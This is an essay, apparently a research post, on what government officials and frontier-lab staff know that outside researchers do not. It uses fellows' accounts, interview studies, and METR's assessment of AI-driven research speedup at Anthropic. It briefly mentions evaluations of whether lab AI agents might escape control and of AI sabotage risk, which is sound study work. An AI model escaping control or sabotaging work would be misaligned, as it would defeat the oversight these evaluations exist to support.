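Irving says that technical research often informs important policy choices, but gives few other examples. One is the institute's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model, which attracted wide attention in the British and other governments. Irving says that much of the rest happens "behind the scenes", without giving details. An official may have good reasons for withholding them, but researchers cannot check the claim without them.

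People inside an institution can also miss how unusual their work is. *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* (Lenhart, 2026) argues that committee staff do most of the serious work on technology policy in Congress. Anna Lenhart was a technologist and aide there from 2020 to 2023 and watched a House subcommittee investigate Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Over 16 months, the subcommittee received almost 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. Lenhart describes this as "what I now understand to have been historic" work, which suggests its importance was less clear at the time.

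Public headcounts are the evidence that such work has become harder. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 and 1,170 in 2023. The sharpest fall came in 1995, when Speaker Newt Gingrich carried out a promise to cut committee staff by a third. Someone who arrived in 2020 could not have noticed this from the office, because the staff had left 25 years earlier. A desk researcher could find it in a Congressional Research Service report.

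### What officials can use

Ball presents the drop to five minutes per question in a White House staffer's first month as a shortage of time rather than a learning curve. He says a staffer is lucky to have even five minutes and is more likely to have "negative time". Career officials also sent him memos that gave him two hours to approve a policy and left out the background. An outsider who sends a White House office a long report is competing with these demands on staffers' time.

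Congressional staff sometimes have days rather than minutes, but they must compress the result even more. Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent a year, starting in January 2025, as a fellow with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* describes how she helped prepare him for Commerce Committee hearings. She and her colleagues took two to five days to research the topic and the witnesses, meet interest groups, and reduce everything to a memo of a few pages. They then wrote questions that the senator could ask, and the witness could answer, in five minutes. A researcher could look up the five-minute limit but might not realise that such an office would use a 60-page report mainly as a source of one or two good questions.

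Timing matters too. Nickelson once rewrote hearing questions while brushing her teeth because of a devastating flood in New Mexico, and on another day the theft of $400,000 worth of lobsters upset her plans. When Congress is in recess, there are no hearings, and staff have time for coffee meetings and long-term projects. The congressional calendar is public, so an outsider needs to hear this only once to plan around it.

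Nickelson also brought knowledge into the office. She attended closed-door meetings with chief executives and could ask lobbyists technical questions that, she says, showed their company was not really trying to solve the problem. A desk researcher with the same training might have thought of those questions but would not have been there to ask them or hear the answers.

Segerie has tried several ways of talking to officials, starting with what he calls the "bazooka", which meant delivering urgent talking points regardless of what the official was working on. He now thinks this is acceptable with members of parliament, because there are hundreds of them and one bad meeting does little harm. But it is risky with three or four executive advisers who all know one another.

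Segerie tries to be a "useful assistant" to those advisers. He finds out what they are working on that month and sends a short note about it or introduces them to someone, even if the subject isn't his main concern. Weeks or months later, an adviser may call with a question closer to AI risk. By then he has become a "trusted advisor" and can say more of what he thinks. He acknowledges the danger of never speaking up and ending up a sycophant.

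Listening before talking is standard sales advice that people can learn without a contact in the Élysée. Segerie's description of the notes is more revealing. CeSIA often uses them to show an adviser that a measure is politically safe because another official document already uses the same language. For the same purpose, it uses a poll in which French respondents supported limits on dangerous AI by nine to one. This suggests that advisers worry a good deal about being the first to say something. It also suggests that desk researchers could do much of the work, since they can find the earlier document by reading, though they would still need someone to tell them which adviser was worried about what.

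Segerie says he found "empirically" that the patient approach works better, but he gives no count of meetings or results. AI also became a much bigger political issue during the two years in which he changed his approach, so officials may have become easier to talk to regardless of how he approached them.

The accounts also differ on what officials read. Segerie says that most senior European policymakers he works with don't treat Twitter as a serious source. When CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn page, it found that the vast majority of likes came from people already in its community and that only direct messages had reached policymakers. Likes are a poor measure of who reads a post, though, because a cautious official may read it without liking it. Ball says that everyone in the Trump White House still read the *New York Times* and noticed what it published about them, which few outsiders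 would have expected given how the president talks about the paper.

Written submissions can also work. The White House received just over 10,000 public comments on the Action Plan, and Ball looked at many of them. A small number provided most of the value. He found some specific, practical comments on power for data centres "enormously useful" for getting up to speed. He also read comments from dairy farmers' groups and wanted a section on agriculture, but left it out because he had too few proposals he felt sure of. So outsiders who had never met him influenced his thinking when they sent something he could use almost unchanged.

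### Lessons already in the statute book

Serena Booth's account of working for the Senate Banking Committee contains little secret information. Booth argues that AI already faces a good deal of regulation, because many American laws apply regardless of the technology a company uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, for example, a lender that refuses a loan or offers a worse rate has to explain why. Booth concludes that this effectively rules out deep learning for such decisions, since nobody can adequately explain how the system reached them.

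Banks and mortgage lenders increasingly rely on technology companies for cloud computing and AI models. Booth also points out that the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees much of the mortgage market, can't examine those companies directly. Five of the seven federal financial regulators can, and Booth proposes that Congress give the agency the same power.

Anyone could have found all of this in the statutes, but few AI researchers would have thought to look. Booth thought to ask because of the job, and answering the question took only ordinary legal research. A think tank could get a similar benefit by asking a banking committee's staff which gaps in the law worry them.

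Wagstaff, who was in the same group of six AI fellows as Booth but worked in a different Senate office that year, concluded that the United States has "almost no federal AI regulation (so far)". The two fellows' statements are compatible if Wagstaff means laws written specifically for AI and Booth means any law that applies to it. But the difference matters to someone choosing what to work on, who might propose a new AI statute after reading Wagstaff's slides but might first check what the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can already do after reading Booth's talk. Neither summary would be a safe guide to the whole subject.

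### Credit, luck and who writes the accounts

Segerie says about 70% of CeSIA's work is private and consists of memos and letters that each go to a single policymaker. He describes the organisation's website as a showcase that shows little of the staff's daily work. He also predicts that perhaps 90% of policy work inside governments is largely invisible. He is well placed to estimate the first figure, but the second is a guess about thousands of people he has never met. Even if 90% is too high, researchers who rely on public statements probably see an unrepresentative part of the work.

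Private work makes it very hard to say who deserves credit for a result. Segerie opens with 14 questions about events in AI governance, such as who persuaded Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, to take AI risks seriously. Because the list could look like a claim of credit, he later added that CeSIA had not been present for the vast majority of these events. He also reports a colleague's objection that public pressure may have created the conditions in which insiders could succeed, and he partly agrees. He still insists that all of it happened "by sheer force of will", but he can't be sure of that, because he admits he doesn't know who was responsible for many of the items.

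Some of Segerie's narrower claims are easier to test. He says that CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and risk thresholds to a questionnaire that the OECD sends to AI companies, and that it drafted a section on dangerous AI behaviour for a UNESCO report. Anyone who obtained the successive drafts could check who wrote what, but that would not show that a company or government behaved differently as a result. His main measure of success, the number of times official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, has the same weakness.

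Testimony is good evidence that a kind of knowledge exists, since Wagstaff could not have listed those refusals without having received them. It is much weaker evidence that the person's judgement was accurate. Ball knew the Action Plan best, yet he misjudged how people would react to it. He expected critics to attack it from every side, as too worried about risk and not worried enough, but it was well received, which he counts as luck. He says this reception made the plan prestigious inside the administration and brought agencies to his office asking how they could help. He also suspects that some of the companies now citing the plan are just flattering the White House.

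Ball acknowledges a bias in his account and says he stressed communication and persuasion, "probably solipsistically", because he is good at them. Carrying out the plan required other skills. He had barely worked with the intelligence agencies, which are among the hardest to coordinate, and he left partly because he thought someone with established relationships there would do better. An adviser with different strengths might have described the same months as mainly a problem of follow-up.

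Irving's account contains the clearest admission of error. While working at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, Irving believed that most technical safety research belonged inside such companies. Two years at the government institute changed that view, which Irving now calls "a bad take" and partly blames on "AI lab blinders". The change shows the risk of relying on what people conclude inside a single institution. Irving now believes that independent research matters more than people in the labs suppose, but this opinion also needs some caution because Irving is about to start an independent research organisation.

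Nearly all these authors have some reason to make the work sound worthwhile. Irving invites experienced researchers to apply for the job Irving is leaving. Segerie runs an organisation that does mostly private work and warns funders that such work may be underfunded. TechCongress, which placed Nickelson, published her account. Wagstaff tells scientists that Congress is "hungry" for their expertise and that one science programme supplied 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings. These claims may all be true, but people who spent a year in an office where nothing happened have less to write about, and fellowships have little reason to publish them.

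Nickelson mentions someone who might have written such an account, another fellow she met halfway through her fellowship. That fellow was excited because their committee was about to hold its first markup of the year, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it, while Nickelson's committee was on its twelfth.

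## What researchers learn by interviewing officials or joining them

Social scientists have spent decades trying to learn what officials know, though the strong version of the insiders' claim is that desk researchers cannot learn it. Some interview officials or sit in on their meetings, and others take temporary jobs beside them. Their studies give a fair idea of how much an outsider can find out in these ways, and of the drawbacks.

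### Nine interviews about a state AI plan

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines what people can do when a state agency uses AI in a decision about them, such as whether they qualify for benefits. The researchers interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, which advises the state, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They spoke to five members before the state released its *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* in July 2026 and the other four afterward. They also read 49 governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina.

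Most of the answer came from reading documents. North Carolina's rules tell agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to tell a benefits claimant that it used AI, the claimant cannot use those rules to force it to. A desk researcher could have found this by reading the document closely.

Gaikwad and colleagues say that governance documents show what officials decided but rarely the limits they worked under, which the interviews helped to explain. For example, the Roadmap gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a date. One member explained that the state had paced some commitments to fit the staff available, because they would have needed "too much effort and human capacity". Another had expected the legislature to do little about AI, which left an executive order and an advisory council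 as the obvious route. A third said they heard more from vendors than from constituents.

A careful reader could have guessed some of this. Two AI bills with enforcement provisions had sat in committee since spring 2025, which suggested that a statute was unlikely. Once the researchers had learned from the interviews about shortages of time and staff, they went back to the documents, with help from a language model, and found signs of these shortages. Vermont's task force, for instance, had written that it lacked time to work out which AI applications state agencies should use. So interviews can be useful even when the answer is already in print, because readers learn from them what to look for.

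Interviews can also mislead, because officials who delayed a commitment for political reasons might still blame a shortage of staff. According to the study, limited capacity, the politics of growth and industry influence could all have contributed. Nine short interviews cannot separate these causes. They show which reasons Council members give, but checking whether those were the real reasons would take other evidence, such as staffing records.

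To protect the members, the researchers left out members' roles and, for the most specific remarks, even their pseudonyms. So readers learn that the people who had to carry out the plan felt overwhelmed, but not which office they worked in. Most studies of officials have this problem. A researcher may learn exactly who decides but be unable to publish the name, having promised anonymity to get the interview, so anyone else who wants to know whom to call has to do their own interviews.

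### Asking about what officials take for granted

Jo Maybin, a researcher at the health think tank The King's Fund, studied how civil servants in England's Department of Health used knowledge. *Knowledge and Knowing in Policy Work* (Maybin, 2013) draws on 60 hours of interviews and observed meetings, mostly from 2010 and 2011. Of the 26 officials she approached for an interview, 23 agreed, so desk researchers may be wrong to assume that officials will refuse to talk. But she needed a sympathetic contact to give her the internal directory, because the department did not publish the names of its middle-ranking staff.

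When Maybin asked what makes someone good at policy work, officials gave semi-official answers. She learned more by asking them to think of an excellent colleague and explain what that person did differently. She also asked people to bring a printout of their calendar for the past three or four weeks and talk her through it, and she would ask why a particular meeting could not have been an email. These questions worked because they focused on particular cases, as did the interviews that drew out what nurses knew about infections in newborns.

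*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 14 experts on AI regulation. The researchers wanted to know how people in policy circles understand the right to an explanation of an AI decision and the right to challenge it, an understanding they say academic publications do not document. Each expert sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision into groups they defined themselves. The experts then discussed a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, first from the perspective of a claimant it had flagged and then from the agency's. Tasks like these can bring out distinctions that people use but would not think to mention.

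Maybin worked out from her interviews and observations how officials got a policy adopted. They found a senior patron, tied the proposal to an agenda that was gaining ground, built agreement around it and prepared for likely criticism. These rules were "nowhere written down", and officials learned them from experience and colleagues' stories. One official had drawn up a strategy without involving the department's senior figures. She blamed its failure on that and knew to seek the directors' support the next time.

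Maybin has published the rules, so anyone can now learn them quickly. Much of what officials had learned from experience was therefore what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people can put into words when asked. The ability to judge which senior patrons are also powerful is harder to pass on, and Maybin counts it as a skill.

Getting into meetings took Maybin far longer than getting interviews. Her middle-ranking interviewees looked uncomfortable when she asked to sit in, and none agreed. One senior official agreed to discuss the idea but never answered her emails or calls. After 12 months, another official suggested that she follow his boss, and she eventually persuaded the boss to let her observe one of his teams. Even then, she had to chase the team's leader every month. She took the difficulty as a sign that the "real work" happened in meetings, where staff could not control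 what an observer saw. Meetings about frontier AI would presumably be even harder to get into when officials are discussing classified test results.

Relationships affect what officials tell researchers, as well as which researchers they let in. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) argues from two case studies that researchers who want to shape AI governance need meaningful relationships with policymakers, and that "translating" their findings into policy language is not enough. The two cases illustrate the argument but are too few to show how often it holds.

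Maybin's research gives some reason to think that it often does. In a later summary, Maybin points out that officials cannot discuss a new policy with outsiders without revealing something about it. They therefore preferred people who wanted to protect the department's reputation or at least stay on good terms with it. In return, officials learned things such as how a system works in practice, which people rarely write down because it seems too mundane, keeps changing or contradicts official policy. But this preference gives researchers who depend on officials' trust a reason not to publish anything that would embarrass them.

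### Six months in a Whitehall policy team

Outsiders find it especially hard to see what happens to research once it reaches a government department. Shaxson, Hood and colleagues (2024) found in *The knowledge broker within* that some British civil servants act as brokers between evidence and policy inside their own department. Whether an academic's report influences policy may therefore depend on a civil servant the academic has never met.

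In 2009, Alex Stevens, a social policy academic at the University of Kent, spent six months as a policy adviser, just below the senior grades, in a British civil service team that worked on crime and social policy. *Telling policy stories* (Stevens, 2011) describes what he observed on the job and what five colleagues told him in interviews at the end.

Stevens's colleagues asked him to draft a short passage on how much a social problem cost the country. The research was very uncertain, so he added caveats, which they quickly removed. He put some back whenever the draft returned to him. When an analyst in another department objected to the figures, the colleague in charge, whom Stevens calls Phillip, replied that they were reliable because an academic had produced them. Stevens answered that he would never have published them without the caveats. Phillip told him, "We don't want to overclaim,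 but we need to sell the policy."

The published document repeated an unsupported headline estimate from an earlier government report and put some of the caveats in an annex. A desk researcher could have spotted the weak figure and the annex, but could not have known that the team had received the caveats from the start and spent weeks arguing about the passage. Phillip also had a clearer summary of the research and had reasons not to use it. Without knowing this, the researcher could easily have concluded that officials did not understand the uncertainty and needed such a summary.

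Stevens also saw how little can follow from a successful briefing. Richard Wilkinson, a well-known researcher on inequality, presented evidence to senior officials that inequality causes a wide range of social problems. The chair and the discussant called it "compelling" and "convincing". The next morning Stevens emailed his colleagues to ask what policies should follow, and nobody replied. The man at the desk opposite asked, "didn't we already know that?" When Stevens raised inequality in another meeting, he heard that "the Gini coefficient is not a policy lever that we can pull". (The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of income inequality.)

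Wilkinson could reasonably have left that seminar thinking it had gone well, and so could an AI researcher who hears the same compliments after briefing officials on the risks of frontier models. Because he was still there the next day, Stevens noticed that no proposal followed. An interviewer might have missed this, because people seldom think to mention what nobody proposed.

Interviews and daily contact sometimes gave Stevens different answers to the same question. One interviewee said, "it's the job of officials to tell truth to power". But when Stevens told a team meeting that current policies were failing, nobody disagreed, and Phillip joked that he would love to see Stevens say it to a minister. Everyone laughed, which Stevens took to mean that nobody could seriously imagine doing so. Another official told Stevens that when evidence was emerging that a high-profile policy did not work,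 his boss had jokingly invited him to suggest a rethink and "see how far that takes you in your career". So officials will sometimes describe their own self-censorship, though perhaps only to someone they have come to know.

In pubs after work, colleagues told Stevens that ambitious civil servants should avoid specialising, make themselves useful and find senior supporters. On a staff web forum, a typical view of how long to stay in a job was "never less than two years, never more than three". He also noticed that men built useful connections over drinks and football. Even an observer with a desk in the office misses some of what goes on there, as Stevens did when events were for women only.

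Stevens does not claim that his team was typical, and crime is an unusually political subject. He also began his analysis with a list of themes taken partly from his earlier work, which may have influenced what he noticed. AI policy may differ because much of it is new, so officials have had less time to settle on a story that new evidence would complicate. But a team trying to get an AI bill or strategy approved faces the same temptation to leave out caveats.

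Few people who take jobs in AI policy could copy his method. Stevens got his immediate team's permission to write about the work, but he did not ask everyone he observed, partly because they might have behaved differently if they had known. He defends this by arguing that they were powerful people doing public work. A congressional fellow who took notes on colleagues this way would risk losing their trust, and probably any chance of staying on.

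### How the observers changed

Stevens's own behaviour changed within the six months. At an induction session, he learned to make "killer charts", graphs with carefully chosen data and so few categories that the policy lesson seems obvious. He thought these charts hid the choices behind them, but he still made them. When a senior official used one, unprompted, to argue for more urgent action, he knew that the many hours he had spent "manipulating that data" had "not been in vain".

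He resisted in other ways, by repeatedly restoring the caveats, criticising current policy in front of his team, and asking awkward questions about inequality. It probably helped that he was an academic on a short placement and did not need a promotion from his colleagues. He had learned to present evidence as they did without coming to share their view of what it showed, which would have been harder for someone who hoped to make a career there.

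Maybin never worked for the department, but she too began to act like the officials she was studying. To get into meetings, she found a powerful patron and worked through contacts of contacts, much as officials did to get a policy adopted. She says she was "sharing in some of their know-how". Her experience is good evidence that an outsider can acquire part of that know-how by practice.

Maybin also noticed that she formed beliefs the way the officials did. Officials who visited a hospital or clinic came back confident that they understood what things were "really like". Her time with the officials gave her a similarly strong sense of what sounded right when she later analysed her notes. She may well have been right, but as the case of Kahneman's officer candidates showed, feeling strongly that you understand something is poor evidence that you do. Her rules would have been more convincing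 if she had used them to predict which of the department's proposals would survive.

### What fellowships and courses show

Researchers more commonly spend time inside government through fellowships and secondments. In 2021 Britain's Economic and Social Research Council began placing academics with government hosts, such as the Cabinet Office and the Scottish Government, for 18 months at a time. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton (2025) summarise their evaluation of the scheme in *Beyond barriers*.

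They found that fellows shaped their placements to suit themselves, and that what they saw depended on the role they chose. Some became analysts with a narrow task, which was the easiest role to combine with a university job but kept them at a distance from policy discussions. Many ran a research project, as they would have done at their universities, and then had trouble publishing it. Others moved between teams and connected people. They saw the most of how government worked but sometimes clashed with its established procedures. Two fellows could therefore each spend 18 months in the Cabinet Office and learn quite different things. When some fellows arrived, their hosts were unsure what the fellows were there to do.

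Publishing often caused tension. Confidentiality rules, limits on access to data, and a cautious official culture restricted what fellows could write. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to pass inside knowledge to desk researchers, because fellows may be unable to share much of what they learn. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton suggest settling publication rights in the agreement before a placement starts.

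Observers have judged the British scheme broadly successful, and it expanded in 2023. But the evaluation's main findings concern what hindered the fellows and what would help them. They do not show how much the fellows learned about government, or whether they could have learned as much from a series of good interviews.

The numbers that American programmes publish also do not measure what fellows learn. Horizon's 80 or more fellows and TechCongress's 15 for 2026 only count posts filled. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, but a long record does not measure learning either. The impressive jobs that former fellows go on to are not a measure of it, since competitive programmes choose people who would probably have done well anyway.

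A programme could learn more at little cost by putting the same questions to new fellows and to finalists who narrowly missed a place, such as who would have to approve a given proposal and what those people would object to. It could ask again a year later and check both sets of answers against what happened. If the finalists who stayed outside government improved as much as the fellows, the year in government would have added little to this kind of knowledge.

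Short courses mostly pass knowledge the other way, from researchers to officials. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes a three-day event for 25 congressional staff from both parties. They heard about deepfakes, the workforce, competition from China and the large models that underlie many AI products. The account summarises what the speakers said, but includes no test of what the staff understood afterwards or whether they used any of it.

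The Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, runs a fellowship to train mid-career staff in AI policy. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer. Researchers who teach on such programmes could learn about officials from the questions officials ask. For example, if a staffer asks whether a rule would cover a company back home, the speaker learns what the office cares about.

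### What passes on, and how long it lasts

Interviews worked well for learning officials' reasons and working rules. North Carolina's Council members could explain why the Roadmap took the form it did, and Maybin's officials could describe how to build support for a proposal. It is therefore too strong to say that outsiders cannot learn these things. They need access and good questions, and should look for other evidence where officials have a motive to give a flattering answer.

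This kind of knowledge also seems to last. In a 1974 study of the British Treasury, which Maybin quotes, Hugh Heclo and Aaron Wildavsky found that officials' "supreme skill" lay in personal relations and that they learned the job by making recommendations and seeing how others reacted. Maybin found much the same in a different department nearly four decades later. A new AI policy researcher could learn a good deal from either study, although neither is about AI.

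Researchers could learn some things only by joining officials, such as by noticing that nobody answered an email about inequality or hearing what made a team laugh. But one person's stay can inform many others. Stevens took six months to learn what became of his caveats, which his readers can learn in an afternoon. They would still struggle to recognise the same thing happening in their own meetings.

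Maybin makes the best case that some knowledge cannot pass to outsiders at all. Even if she had correctly identified the department's unwritten rules, knew who was in favour and had strong social skills, she thinks she could not step into an official's job the next day and do it as well as the official, because part of the knowledge comes only from doing the work. She did not test this, but it is plausible and agrees with Ryle's argument about the chess player who has memorised every maxim.

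But desk researchers rarely need to do an official's job. They need to know enough to write a proposal that an official could use, or to judge which of two bills has the better chance. Maybin's thought experiment does not show that outsiders can't learn that much. An outsider could not run the meeting, and this is often what people mean when they say "you can't learn this from outside", but the outsider might still be able to learn what the meeting was likely to decide.

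Knowledge of particular people is easy to pass on in conversation but goes out of date quickly. Suppose civil servants stay in a post for about two and a half years, as the web forum advised, and a researcher maps who decides what by interviewing them at random points in their postings. About half of them will have moved on within 15 months, and nearly all within two and a half years. Maybin finished her interviews in August 2011, so few of her interviewees would have been in the same jobs when her book came out in 2016. Her account of how officials choose a patron would still have been useful then, even though a list of the patrons would not.

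Institutions have trouble keeping this knowledge too. The Department of Health had tried to store what its staff knew in a document system, but Maybin found that officials wanted to talk to the person who had written the notes. When that person left, the department lost their contacts as well as their knowledge. Staff turnover was also a problem for the British fellowships, because a fellow whose only contact changed jobs could lose access. Flinders and Benson-Egglenton recommend giving each fellow more than one contact.

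## What staff of frontier labs know that outsiders do not

Outsiders can read a government's statutes, budgets and much of its correspondence, but frontier labs publish much less about themselves. This makes it harder to say what lab staff know that outsiders don't.

Lab staff know about unreleased results, such as the test scores of a model that nobody outside the company has used. They may also know how the company actually makes decisions, for example whose objection can delay a release. Many also have the craft of building and testing models, including a sense of which of ten possible experiments is worth running. An employee could email the test scores to a journalist in a minute. Explaining how decisions get made might take an afternoon, and passing on the craft could take years, so the strong version of the insiders' claim depends mostly on the craft.

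### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much an outsider can learn comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

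METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, internal training metrics, staff surveys, and figures on headcount and computing power. It also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) singles out the dates on which each model became available to most Anthropic staff. Outsiders usually see a model only at its launch, so they can't tell how long the company's researchers have been using it to build the next one.

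METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR said it would not have been surprising if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. After October 2025 it rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic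 may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex real-world work.

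Even Anthropic's own staff had not settled the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run.

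### How much readers could work out

Outsiders had some useful figures before METR arrived. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before the company had coding agents. Anthropic warned that this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that a model called Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thought the real increase was somewhat lower.

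In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code might increase a researcher's overall output. Cobb-Douglas, a standard formula in economics, raises the eightfold increase to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was half, the rise in code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. A more cautious version, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, gave between 2.3 and 2.7. Both estimates depend on new code being worth as much as old code, so they are too high if Claude simply writes longer programs. METR pointed out that internal data could at least partly settle such doubts.

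How fast models improve depends on computing power and on whether the ideas work, as well as on researchers' output. Still, anyone who did this arithmetic in July had good reason to suspect a large acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's finding is what had "obviously" been happening, though that is easier to say after an evaluator has published a number.

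Anthropic's public statement was less helpful. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure, according to Brinsa. Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

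METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not see how close Anthropic thought it was. The report put one indicator at less than two, which was accurate because the figure was 1.97, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Stevens saw something similar in Whitehall, where his colleagues removed the caveats from a draft before anyone outside the team could read it.

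Some of METR's criticisms did not require secret data. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections to the report's staff survey included the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions. A social scientist who had the questionnaire but knew nothing about AI could have raised all three.

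*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much public documents can reveal. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra compared the public version with Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation by AI plausibly be the cause. Earlier that week, the company had written in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

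On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expected progress counts as much as observed progress, so the statement doesn't confirm that Anthropic had measured a doubling. Cotra had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had met the threshold, but outsiders can't check the expectations behind the company's own conclusion.

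### Secrecy or skill?

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists what was removed, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

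Labs don't always redact this much. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A competitor would presumably learn less from that study than from an explanation of what was speeding up Anthropic's research.

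Most of what Anthropic removed, such as the forecasts, seems to have been what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which a person could write down. Half a year of one person's time was enough to reach conclusions that a co-founder recognised, which would probably not have been possible if outsiders had mainly lacked the craft of building models. Much of the gap between what Anthropic knew and what the public knew was therefore due to secrecy.

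But METR's staff test models for a living, so they already knew much of the craft. They could also ask Anthropic's researchers to explain the numbers. A lawyer with the same files and no one to explain them might have learned much less. METR's task was also to estimate how fast the models were improving, which is much easier than building a better model.

METR depended on Anthropic for its evidence, too. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. In 2025, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI, METR had warned that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

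It is harder to say how much of a lab's craft is tacit, because labs also keep secret the parts they could explain. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview, it said the gains it could identify had come from human research and not from AI. It called its interviews with the people responsible its most direct evidence for this, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. An outsider cannot tell whether those researchers followed a method that would fit on two pages or relied on a feel for the work that they could not explain.

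### What people say after they leave

Former employees are the best public source on how labs make decisions. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, published *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025, shortly after leaving the company. Soon after he joined, he asked about the plan for the next quarter and learned that there wasn't one. Ideas came from all over the company, and a small team built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks. He also said that OpenAI paid close attention to Twitter, so someone there would probably see a viral post about the company and consider it. An advocate who had learned from Segerie that European officials ignore Twitter would have needed different advice for OpenAI.

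French-Owen thought that OpenAI did more safety work than outsiders might guess, mostly on practical dangers such as abuse and self-harm, and that it published too little of that work. He was able to pass all of this on in one blog post. But the company roughly tripled in size during his year there, and his description of how it planned its work was already becoming outdated when he wrote it.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI (AI that can do most work about as well as people), left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he accepted that companies need some limits on publishing and said he had helped write OpenAI's, but he had come to find them too restrictive. He also wanted to be less biased, because it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He wrote that no frontier lab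 was ready for AGI, as an outsider could also have argued. He added that he did not think this view was controversial among OpenAI's leaders, a judgement that only someone who knew them could make.

Statements from 2026 vary in how much they reveal. In February Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT. She argued in the *New York Times* that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Her argument was clear, but someone who had followed Facebook's history could have made it without working at OpenAI. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Only an insider could know that about Anthropic, but Sharma described no particular decision, so readers could make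 little use of it.

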